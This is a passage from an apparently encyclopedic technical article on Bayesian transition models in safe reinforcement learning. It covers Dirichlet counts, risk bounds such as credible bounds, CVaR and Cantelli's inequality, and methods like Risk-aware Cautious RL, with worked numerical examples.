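# Bayesian one-step transition models in safe reinforcement learning

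## Learning safely with a one-step model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, observes their results and rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some kind of harm rare or limited, and in the demanding version it must do so while it is still learning. One family of methods tries to meet this requirement with a statistical model of how a single action changes the state of the world. The agent updates the model by Bayes' rule after each action and uses it to estimate, before acting, how much harm a course of action is likely to cause.

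### Mistakes that last

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The horizon is the number of future steps considered, and the risk horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which harm counts. When the horizon is unlimited, researchers usually multiply the reward or harm $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that the total stays finite.

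An agent that does not know $P$ has to explore. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* that many standard methods assume the agent will try every action in every state infinitely often. Many also assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Both assumptions are harmless in a video game, because the agent can always restart. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot get itself back into the air. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) give another example in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*: a robot arm that exceeds its torque limit even once may suffer irreversible damage.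 Ordinary exploration rules make this worse because they reward the agent for going where it has rarely been, including places it may be unable to leave, such as the bottom of a crater.

### Two ways to limit harm

The first common requirement limits the probability of ever entering a set $U$ of unsafe states within the risk horizon:

$$\Pr_\pi\left(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\right) \le \delta .$$

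The second attaches a cost $c(s,a)$ to undesirable events and keeps the expected total within a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d .$$

An MDP with a budget of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. If the agent knows $P$ and the problem is small, linear programming solves a CMDP exactly. The best policy may have to choose at random between actions to use up the budget without exceeding it.

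A simple inequality links the two requirements. Let the cost be 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The number of unsafe visits is then at least 1 whenever there is any, so

$$\Pr_\pi\left(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\right) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{number of visits to } U\right],$$

and a policy that keeps the expected number of visits below $\delta$ also meets the first requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a conservative approximation, which researchers use because the probability constraint is hard to handle directly. How conservative it is depends on what happens after an accident. If harm ends the episode, the two sides are equal. If the agent has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state and then stays there for ten steps, the expected count is 0.1, ten times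 the probability.

A budget on expected cost does not distinguish a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode from one that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred, though few people would call them equally safe. Discounting also gives later accidents less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of an immediate crash, so a discounted budget of 0.01 would allow a 2.7% probability of crashing at that step.

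### What the model contributes

A one-step transition model estimates $P(s'|s,a)$, the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. One advantage is that every observed transition is a data point. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and records whether each one ends in harm. This gives it 1,000 outcomes, each of which applies only to the policy used in that episode. The same episodes contain 100,000 transitions, which remain valid evidence when the policy changes.

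The second convenience is that the model can simulate any policy, including one that the agent has never run. The probability of a whole path is a product of one-step terms:

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_H) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. One can sum over the paths that touch $U$, or draw many paths at random and count. Either way the agent can examine a dangerous plan without carrying it out, although repeating a one-step prediction many times also compounds its errors.

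### Updating by counting

A model estimated from limited data can be wrong, so a Bayesian agent tracks its uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible models. The initial distribution, called the prior, expresses what the designer believes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule reweights each model by how well it predicted the observed transitions, which gives the posterior. Averaging the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior, gives a single distribution for the next state, called the posterior predictive.

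For an action with two outcomes, harm or no harm, the unknown is one number, the hazard $\theta$. The convenient prior is the Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $n$ attempts with $k$ accidents the posterior is $\text{Beta}(a+k,\,b+n-k)$. The probability of harm on the next attempt is its mean:

$$\Pr(\text{harm next}) = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

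With $a=b=1$, which treats all accident probabilities as equally likely beforehand, 20 attempts without an accident give an estimated accident probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%. The raw frequency would be zero, and an agent that relied on it would treat the action as harmless after only 20 attempts.

Most actions have more than two possible outcomes, and the Dirichlet distribution extends the same arithmetic to any finite number. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard version, in which the agent stores a count $\alpha_{s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$ of each state-action pair and adds one each time it observes that transition. The posterior predictive probability of $s'$ is $\alpha_{s'}$ divided by the sum of the counts for that pair. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile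 Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) still uses this method, and describes a starting count of 1 for every outcome as the common choice when there is no prior knowledge.

A rover that tries to cross a patch of sand may succeed, slip sideways or get stuck. Suppose it succeeds in eight of ten attempts and slips in the other two.

| | Crosses | Slips | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
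| Observed in ten attempts | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Posterior count | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Posterior predictive | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Posterior predictive if the eleventh attempt is a slip | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |

The slip in the last row lowers the estimated chance of getting stuck, because any attempt that ends in some other way is slight evidence against it. The rover has never been stuck, so the remaining 7.7% comes entirely from the prior. *EUBRL* (2025) gives the general decomposition. If the prior counts sum to $\alpha_0$, the posterior predictive after $n$ attempts is a weighted average of the observed frequencies, with weight $n/(n+\alpha_0)$, and the prior mean, with weight $\alpha_0/(n+\alpha_0)$. Here the weights are 10/13 and 3/13. The observed frequency of getting stuck is zero, so the estimate is 3/13 times the prior mean of one third, or 7.7%.

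That influence is modest, but it grows with the number of outcomes. In a world of 1,000 states, 100 of them unsafe, a count of 1 for each state gives every action a starting hazard of 10%. Ten safe attempts lower it to 9.9%, and even 1,000 safe attempts lower it only to 5%. A designer can make learning much faster by restricting the counts to nearby states, but any state left out then permanently has probability zero in the model.

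Counting also requires states to recur, which they hardly ever do in continuous environments. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Dirichlet counts for discrete problems and an ensemble of neural networks for continuous ones. The networks start with equal weights, and the agent multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave to the observed outcome. Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions, are the other common substitute for counting.

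### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the agent has tried action A 100 times and seen one accident, and has tried action B 10,000 times and seen 100 accidents. Under a weak prior with mean 1%, $\text{Beta}(0.01,\,0.99)$, the posterior predictive probability of an accident is exactly 1% for both actions.

The posteriors behind that shared figure differ greatly. The standard deviation of a Beta or Dirichlet probability with mean $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(N+1)}$, where $N$ is the sum of all counts, including the prior's. This is 0.99 percentage points for A and 0.10 for B. The probability that the true hazard exceeds 2% is 13.5% for A and practically zero for B.

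Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is true, and more data can reduce it. It is high for action A and low for action B. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the hazard exactly. At a known hazard of 1%, nobody can predict whether the next attempt will cause harm, just as nobody can predict the flip of a fair coin, the stock example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Another 10,000 trials of B would not reduce this randomness.

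The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the designer describes the problem. As *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. For example, if a rover gains a sensor for sand depth, an accident rate that looked like 1% everywhere may turn out to be high in deep sand and almost zero elsewhere.

The distinction matters to an agent that is still learning, because it can usually wait, gather information from a safe distance or choose something more familiar if it knows that A might be three times as dangerous as it looks. It also matters when the agent plans to repeat an action, because the agent would underestimate the same hazard each time. It may not matter for a single forced choice, since the chance of harm on the next attempt is 1% whether the agent picks A or B. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians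 often make this argument.

### Where the approach came from

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea of keeping an explicit distribution over unknown dynamics to dual control, a topic in 1960s control theory. Transition counts entered reinforcement learning around the turn of the century. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, a 1999 paper by Richard Dearden and colleagues that went online in 2013, used the posterior to estimate both how much the agent would learn from an action and how much reward it would receive. In 2000 Malcolm Strens proposed drawing one model from the posterior, planning as if it were true, and drawing a new one later. Michael Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP of 2002 made the counts part of the state, so that a plan could account for what the agent would learn along the way. Exact planning in Duff's version is infeasible beyond toy problems, because even with 10 physical states,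 a plan ten steps deep can reach $10^{10}$ combinations of state and counts.

In this work the posterior served to learn quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel turned it to safety in 2012. They asked that the agent always be able to get home. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $L$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\left[B_{s_0}\right]\right] \ge L .$$

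Here $\beta$ is the posterior over models $P$, $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled at a random time $T$, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent returns to its home state $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. The condition applies to whole policies. Moldovan and Abbeel show by example that a list of forbidden states would not work, because the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent returns to them.

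The averaged model, or posterior predictive, is not enough because it can be right about one step and wrong about a sequence. Consider a room whose door either always opens when pushed or never does, with probability one half each. The averaged model gives each push an independent 50% chance of success, so it predicts that an agent that keeps pushing will almost certainly get out. In fact, the agent has a 50% chance of staying inside forever, because every push depends on the same unknown.

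Deciding whether a safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan in the averaged model after all, but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\min\left(0,\;P_{s,a,s'} - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the agent knows the transition probabilities and grows more negative with epistemic uncertainty. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the penalised value never exceeds the true probability of return. For the door, the penalty is −0.5 per push and the lower bound is 0, which is safe but pessimistic because the true probability is one half. Half the penalty would give the exact answer, and Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their own grid worlds.

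Their main test was a simulated rover on a real height map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so there was no way back from many moves. They measured how much 15,000 steps reduced the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the rover's height map. With ordinary exploration, the rover got stuck in a crater and reduced entropy by 3,214. Safe exploration reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. A 98% constraint in the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint.

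So on this terrain, caution helped the rover learn more. The largest gain, though, came when the rover was allowed up to a 30% chance of being unable to return, and the comparison covers a single stretch of ground. The rover could also see slopes from a distance and revise its estimates for squares it had not yet entered. By contrast, an agent with an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state and action can learn about a dangerous action only by taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel considered learning about a state before visiting it critical for safety, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) took up their idea of returnability with a model that shares information between neighbouring states. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (2017) instead combined the Bayesian model with the CMDP, using a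 cost function that penalises undesirable situations. Mitta and colleagues kept the Dirichlet transition counts and used them to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

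## What a bound on risk asserts, and how much data it needs

An agent with a posterior over models has a separate estimate of a policy's risk for each model it still considers possible. To compare the risk with a limit, it must reduce these estimates to a single number. Researchers do this in several ways, and the results are all called bounds on risk, though they permit very different behaviour.

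### Four statements about the same evidence

For a fixed policy, let $R_M$ be the risk under model $M$, meaning either the probability of harm within the risk horizon or the expected cost. The simplest summary is the posterior mean of $R_M$. A credible bound is a posterior quantile of $R_M$, so the 95% credible bound is the smallest $q$ for which $\Pr(R_M \le q \mid \text{data}) \ge 0.95$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of $R_M$ over the worst models, such as the worst 5% by posterior probability, so it also depends on how far their risk exceeds the credible bound.

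A confidence set needs no prior. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a rule that turns any dataset into a set $C$ of models, such that

$$\Pr_{\text{data}\sim M}(M \in C) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every allowed model } M .$$

The bound on risk is the largest $R_M$ of any model $M$ in the set. Whichever allowed model is true, the bound holds with probability at least 95% over the datasets the agent might have collected.

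Suppose an agent has taken an action $n$ times without harm, and the risk is the probability $\theta$ that the next attempt causes harm. A uniform prior on $\theta$ gives the posterior $\text{Beta}(1,\,n+1)$, and all four numbers have simple formulas.

| Statement about the hazard | After $n$ harmless trials | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | $1/(n+2)$ | 0.98% |
| 95% credible bound $q$ | $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$ | 2.92% |
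| CVaR over the worst 5% of models | $q+(1-q)/(n+2)$ | 3.87% |
| 95% confidence limit | $1-0.05^{1/n}$ | 2.95% |

The credible bound and the confidence limit nearly agree here, but only because the prior is uniform. The four measures can also differ widely. Suppose a cable either always holds or always snaps, with a posterior probability of 4% that it always snaps. The average risk is 4%. The 95% credible bound is zero, because more than 95% of the probability lies on the model in which the cable holds. CVaR over the worst 5% is 80%, and the confidence limit is 100% until a trial rules out the model in which it snaps. An agent with a 5% risk limit would use the cable under the average or the credible bound, but not under CVaR or the confidence limit.

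A wrong prior distorts all three posterior statements. If a confident designer chose $\text{Beta}(1,\,999)$, whose mean is 0.1%, then after the same 100 harmless trials the average would be 0.09%, the credible bound 0.27% and the CVaR 0.36%. If the true hazard is 2%, an agent still has a 13% chance of seeing 100 harmless trials, and it would then report risks between 5 and 22 times too low. CVaR doesn't correct the error, because it averages over the worst models using the same mistaken probabilities. The credible bound holds 95% of the time on average over problems drawn from the prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it holds that often for a particular problem that the prior made very unlikely.

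The confidence limit stays at 2.95% and covers the true 2%. However, it fails for up to 5% of datasets, and it assumes that the true model is among those allowed. That assumption would be false if the model holds the hazard constant but the hazard grows as a part wears out. An agent that recomputes the limit after every trial and acts on the first favourable result also loses the 95% guarantee, unless the procedure accounts for the repeated checks. Some Gaussian process methods construct confidence sets for continuous dynamics.

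### Steps, episodes and the whole of learning

A limit on risk also has to specify the period it covers, because the same one-step probability can imply very different risks over many steps. Suppose the posterior predictive probability of harm is 1% for the next step, and the agent plans to repeat the action 1,000 times. If the agent knows that the hazard is exactly 1% per step, the probability of harm over 1,000 steps is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. If instead there is a 1% chance that the action always harms and a 99% chance that it never does, the probability over 1,000 steps is still 1%. With a uniform prior and 98 harmless trials, the one-step probability is again 1%, and the 1,000-step probability is 91%.

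So a 1% limit per step allows almost any total risk over 1,000 steps. Adding up the limits gives a valid bound on the total, but the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and is then useless. A short rolling horizon has a similar weakness. An agent that keeps the risk of each successive ten-step block at 1% can accumulate a 63% risk over a 1,000-step episode.

Risk also accumulates across episodes when the limit applies to each episode separately. With a 1% risk in each of 1,000 training episodes, the designer should expect ten harmful ones. To hold the risk of the whole training run to 1%, the agent's risk would need to average about 0.001% per episode, or about one in 100 million per step if each episode has 1,000 steps.

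### How much evidence a small hazard takes

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the hazard exceeds $x$ after $n$ harmless trials is $(1-x)^{n+1}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the credible bound in the table above, and solving for $n$ gives the number of trials an agent needs:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)} - 1 \approx \frac{3}{x}.$$

| Hazard to certify at 95% | Harmless trials needed |
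|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |
| 0.01% | 29,955 |

A single accident raises the number of trials needed to certify a hazard below 1% from 298 to 472. Even if the action is acceptable, with a true hazard of 0.5%, half the limit, the agent has a 78% chance of at least one accident during 298 trials, so certifying the action by experience exposes the agent to most of the risk that the certificate should prevent.

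The same arithmetic applies to longer periods. Certifying a 1% risk over an episode takes about 298 harmless episodes, and if every step carries the same hazard, counting steps instead of episodes doesn't change the amount of data needed. An agent therefore cannot use its own record to certify a 1% risk over its entire learning period, because it would need a harmless record 298 times as long as that period.

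When disasters are rare, the prior has to supply the evidence that the trials don't. After 1,000 harmless trials, a uniform prior supports an upper bound of 0.30% on the hazard. Lowering that bound to 0.01% with the same trials would require a prior worth nearly 29,000 additional harmless trials, so about 97% of the evidence would come from the prior. That may be reasonable if the prior is based on engineering tests or data from a fleet of similar machines. But a default prior chosen for convenience can introduce a comparable assumption unintentionally. For example, $\text{Beta}(0.01,\,0.99)$ puts 95% of its probability on hazards below 0.6% before the first trial, even though it looks weak because its counts sum to only 1.

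One-step models can reduce the data needed to bound the risk of a disaster that consists of more common events. Suppose a rover falls only if it slips three times in a row, and it has slipped 50 times in 1,000 attempts. The 95% credible upper bound on the probability of a single slip is about 6.3%, and cubing it gives 0.025% for three in a row. Supporting the same figure by observing whole sequences would take about 12,000 harmless sequences of three, or 36,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that slips are independent given the model, and it greatly underestimates the risk if one patch of ice causes all three.

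### Caution inside the Bellman equation

Planning algorithms usually rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value $V(s)$ of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the best action. A Bayesian risk MDP changes the second term:

$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{ r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{P\sim\phi(s,a)}\!\left[\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\right]\right\}.$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the posterior over the transition probabilities for that state and action, and $\rho$ is a quantile or CVaR over that posterior. If $\rho$ were the mean, this would be ordinary planning in the averaged model. In practice, the agent draws a batch of transition distributions from the posterior and computes the expected next value under each. It then sorts the results and takes the one at the chosen rank for a quantile, or averages the lowest ones for CVaR. It repeats this process over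 all states until the values converge.

Suppose a harmless next state is worth 1 and a harmful one 0. After 100 harmless trials, starting from a uniform prior on the probability of harm, the posterior distribution of the expected next value has a mean of 0.990, a 5% quantile of 0.971 and a CVaR over the worst 5% of 0.961.

Zhou and Xie proposed this treatment of model uncertainty for single decisions in 2015, and Lin and colleagues extended it to MDPs in 2022. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use CVaR, while *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* uses the quantile. A level near 1 is cautious in the CVaR paper, but in the quantile paper the cautious levels are near 0.

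The quantile paper includes an example in which planning with the averaged model goes wrong. This version uses illustrative numbers and a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, for a total value of 5. A risky action gives no reward now and leads to a state that gives 1 at every step forever, with posterior probability 90%, or −2 forever, with probability 10%. The two outcomes are worth 9 and −18, so the mean is 6.3 and the averaged model recommends the risky action. At the 10% quantile the risky action is worth −18, so the agent chooses the safe one. At the 11% quantile the risky action is worth 9, because the bad outcome has only 10% probability. CVaR avoids this jump because it averages over the worst outcomes, and over the worst 11% it is −15.5.

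The equation applies $\rho$ afresh at every step, as though the environment drew a new model each time, so $V$ is not itself a quantile of the policy's return. Maximising that quantile directly is NP-hard under general uncertainty about the transitions. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off* proves that $V$ can nevertheless serve as a lower bound. If there are $S$ states and each step uses the quantile level

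$$\bar\alpha = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/S},$$

then the return of a fixed policy is at least the computed value, in all states at once, with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof first bounds the computed value in each state. With posterior probability at least $1-\bar\alpha$, it is no higher than the reward plus the discounted next value under the true model. The posteriors for different states are independent, so this holds in all $S$ states with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In that case, repeatedly applying the true model's Bellman equation never lowers the computed value and converges to the true return, so the computed value is at most the true return. This is a credible bound in the sense defined earlier, with the same dependence on the prior. It is also demanding, since a 90% guarantee requires the 0.66% quantile at every step with 16 states and roughly the 0.01% quantile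 with 1,000.

### How caution should change as data accumulate

Both papers show that a fixed level of caution relaxes by itself. After $N_s$ visits to a state under a fixed policy, the quantile shifts the estimated next value by an average of approximately

$$z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}[V(s')]}{N_s}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile and the variance is that of the next state's value under the true dynamics. Four times the data halves the shift. For the 10% quantile $z_\alpha$ is −1.28, and for CVaR over the worst 10% the corresponding factor is −1.75. Planning over many steps can multiply the one-step shift by up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

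These large-sample results apply to an action whose outcomes have all occurred often enough for the posterior to be approximately normal. They don't apply to a disaster that has never happened. The pessimism about such a disaster is roughly the $3/n$ from the trial count above, or whatever value the prior implies.

Fixed caution can stop an agent from learning, even though it relaxes. The quantile paper describes an agent that could find out which of two models is true by taking one harmless exploratory step. The step loses a little reward, and the planner evaluates the states beyond it with the old posterior, as if the agent would learn nothing on arrival. The planner therefore chooses the familiar action, which produces no new information, so it repeats that choice forever. The agent's regret (the total return lost compared with the best policy) grows in proportion to time.

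The remedy in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off* is to raise the quantile level over time, and faster for neglected actions:

$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\left\{1-\delta\,\frac{\text{visits to }(s,a)}{\text{average visits}}\cdot\frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt{k}},\ \underline{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Here $k$ counts planning rounds, $\delta$ sets how strongly the schedule responds to visit counts, and $\underline{\alpha}$ is the most cautious level allowed. With this schedule, the expected regret over $T$ steps, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Wang and Zhou also prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for the full reinforcement learning problem, but for a modified algorithm that adds an exploration bonus. This bonus is largest for the least familiar actions, so it works against caution at the start, when the agent knows least.

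The schedule relaxes less evenly across actions than its description suggests. In one of the paper's tests, with $\delta=10$, $\underline{\alpha}=0.2$ and about 900 planning rounds, an action with average visits is still at the 20% quantile at the end of the run. An action with a tenth of the average visits is at the 75% quantile, and any level above 50% favours actions with more uncertain outcomes. This is sensible when the aim is to find the highest return, but backwards for an agent that must avoid harm, because the action with the shortest safety record becomes the most attractive. A safety limit would work better with a fixed level and a bound that tightens as evidence comes in, with exploration handled separately.

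That test was a variant of Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes. A shortcut dropped the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time, and each attempt to climb out succeeded only 20% of the time. Over 100 runs, the adaptive schedule and all the fixed quantiles had lower regret than posterior sampling, Strens's method of planning with one sampled model at a time. The 30% quantile generally did better than the 50% quantile, but the 10% quantile sometimes did worse than the 30%. In RiverSwim, where the large reward is at the far end of a chain of states, caution hurt performance. With ten states, agents using the 10%, 30% and 50% quantiles all stayed near the start, while the adaptive agent reached the far end.

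Wang and Zhou varied how hard it was to leave a hole in Frozen Lake. When an attempt to escape succeeded 10% of the time, planning for the worst 1% of models worked best of the four settings they tried. The best setting was the worst 10% when the chance of escape was 20%, and the worst 20% when the chance was 60% or 80%. The right amount of caution depended on how long a mistake lasted, which the agent did not know in advance. Planning for the worst 1% took 253 seconds, compared with 34 for the worst 10% and about 10 for posterior sampling.

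Their implementation only roughly approximates CVaR. To represent the worst 1%, it draws 100 models and uses the lowest of the 100 values for each action. Wang and Zhou prove that the expected value of this kind of estimate is never below the true CVaR, so on average the approximation errs towards too little caution.

### Model error and bad luck

In both methods, $\rho$ applies only to uncertainty about the model. Once the agent knows the transition probabilities, it maximises expected return and gives rare large losses no more weight than a CMDP's budget on expected cost does.

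*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) nests one risk measure inside another. The inner measure applies to chance outcomes under a given model, and the outer one to the posterior over models. In the paper's example, a policymaker cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. The inner CVaR is that average under each possible distribution, and the outer CVaR averages the results over the worst half of those distributions.

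The outer layer has less effect as the posterior narrows, but the inner layer still applies. Han and colleagues show this with a betting game in which the agent knows the odds. Ten coins each land heads 60% of the time, and the agent may bet a dollar on whether the next total number of heads will be higher or lower than the current one. An agent that maximises expected winnings abstains only when the current total is 6. With an inner CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, it abstains when the total is between 5 and 7, and with one over the worst fifth, when the total is between 2 and 7. This distinction matters a great deal for rare accidents, because the danger can remain after the agent has finished learning.

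Their algorithm also learns the true transition probabilities in the long run and comes within a chosen tolerance of the best policy. The proof assumes ergodicity and unending random exploration, which are standard assumptions but unacceptable for an agent that can break.

The theorem's explicit data requirement is also very loose, giving a number of samples that is sufficient but clearly not necessary. The formula requires more than 500 billion transitions to come within 0.1 of the best risk value for a problem with 11 states, three actions, costs up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, using an inner CVaR over the worst 50% and an outer CVaR over the worst 60%. In tests on a problem of this size, the algorithm converged within 2,000 steps.

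### Protecting return does not forbid harm

All three methods protect an objective, and none specifies states the agent must not enter. Wang and Zhou note that when holes are easy to leave, falling into one can be worthwhile, as a shorter route or as a way to learn the chance of escape. This is good play in Frozen Lake, but in a real machine the hole might be a collision, and the agent would accept that too if the return were high enough. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off* explicitly separates its subject from safe exploration because the risk it addresses comes from limited data and disappears as data accumulate. Regret bounds do not rule out accidents either, since a total loss that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ can still include a growing number of them.

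The same method can be applied to safety by replacing reward with cost. Taking an upper quantile of the expected next cost at each step gives a credible upper bound on a policy's expected discounted cost, by the same proof with the signs reversed. The agent can compare this bound with the budget of a CMDP. Cantelli's inequality gives a credible bound with less computation, using only the posterior mean and variance of the risk.

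## Estimating risk from transition counts

Mitta and colleagues apply Cantelli's inequality to transition counts in Risk-aware Cautious RL, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. It grew out of a 2022 workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*. The method combines two learners. One uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state from experience, without a model. The other keeps Dirichlet counts, estimates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state in the next few steps, and removes the actions that look too dangerous. The Q-learning learner chooses among the remaining actions. The agent can see which states within a few steps of it are unsafe, and the risk horizon $m$ cannot exceed that range.

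### One action, then retreat

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, which in turn depends on its risk estimates. Mitta and colleagues break this circle by assuming that the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can for the rest of the horizon. Let $\bar P$ be the posterior predictive distribution and $\bar R_n$ the estimated risk over $n$ steps. Then

$$\bar R_n(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'|s,a)\,\bar R_{n-1}(s'),\qquad \bar R_n(s)=\min_a \bar R_n(s,a),$$

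with $\bar R_n(s)=1$ for every unsafe state and $\bar R_0(s)=0$ for every other state. For a two-step horizon, the agent first finds the lowest one-step risk available in each nearby state. It then averages those risks over the possible results of the action it is considering. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a beginner with a remote-controlled helicopter, who climbs a little, lands at once, and tries something bolder only after several repetitions.

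This estimate comes from the averaged model and ignores how much evidence lies behind it, so the method also estimates a variance. Once the retreat actions are fixed, the $m$-step risk is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, because each path to an unsafe state contributes the product of the probabilities along it. Mitta and colleagues replace this polynomial with its first-order Taylor approximation around the posterior means. Under that approximation the mean risk is simply $\bar R_m(s,a)$, and the variance is

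$$\bar V_m(s,a)=\sum_{i,b}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial R_m}{\partial P(j|i,b)}\,\frac{\partial R_m}{\partial P(k|i,b)}\,\text{Cov}\left[P(j|i,b),P(k|i,b)\right].$$

The outer sum runs over states $i$ and actions $b$, and the inner sum runs over pairs of possible next states. If $N$ is the sum of the counts for a state-action pair and $\bar p_j$ is the mean probability of outcome $j$, then the probability of outcome $j$ has variance $\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/(N+1)$, and the probabilities of two different outcomes $j$ and $k$ have covariance $-\bar p_j\bar p_k/(N+1)$. Different state-action pairs have independent posteriors, so the sum includes no covariances between them.

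Cantelli's inequality turns a mean and a variance into a one-sided bound that holds for any distribution. For a required confidence $C$, the bound is

$$\Phi(s,a)=\bar R_m(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V_m(s,a)\,C}{1-C}} .$$

If the mean and variance are right, the posterior probability that the risk is at most $\Phi$ is at least $C$.

### The filter and the safety mode

The designer sets a maximum risk $\Phi_{\max}$, and the agent keeps every action with $\Phi(s,a)\le\Phi_{\max}$. It picks among these at random, giving higher probability to actions with higher estimated reward. If no action passes, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk $\bar R_m$. The required confidence $C(n)$ depends on the number of visits $n$ to the current state. It starts below 1 and falls towards zero as $n$ grows, which lets the agent try less certain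 actions.

In this example, an agent next to one unsafe cell moves away from it, with a horizon of one step. One of the move's five possible results is a slip into the unsafe cell. At $C=0.9$, the square root of $C/(1-C)$ is 3, so $\Phi$ is the mean plus three standard deviations. The table shows three priors from the paper's experiments, with the count for the intended direction first.

| Prior counts | Mean risk | Standard deviation | $\Phi$ at $C=0.9$ | Exact 90% credible bound |
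|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 20% | 16.3 points | 69.0% | 43.8% |
| (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 6.25% | 5.9 points | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1% | 0.99 points | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Cantelli's bound is well above the exact bound in every row because it holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. If $C$ stayed at 0.9, the move would pass a 1% limit only once its counts summed to 400 with no slip into the unsafe cell. That takes 384 harmless attempts starting from the second prior and 300 from the third. If $C$ fell to zero, the second prior would need 84 such attempts and the third would need none.

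### Crossing the bridge

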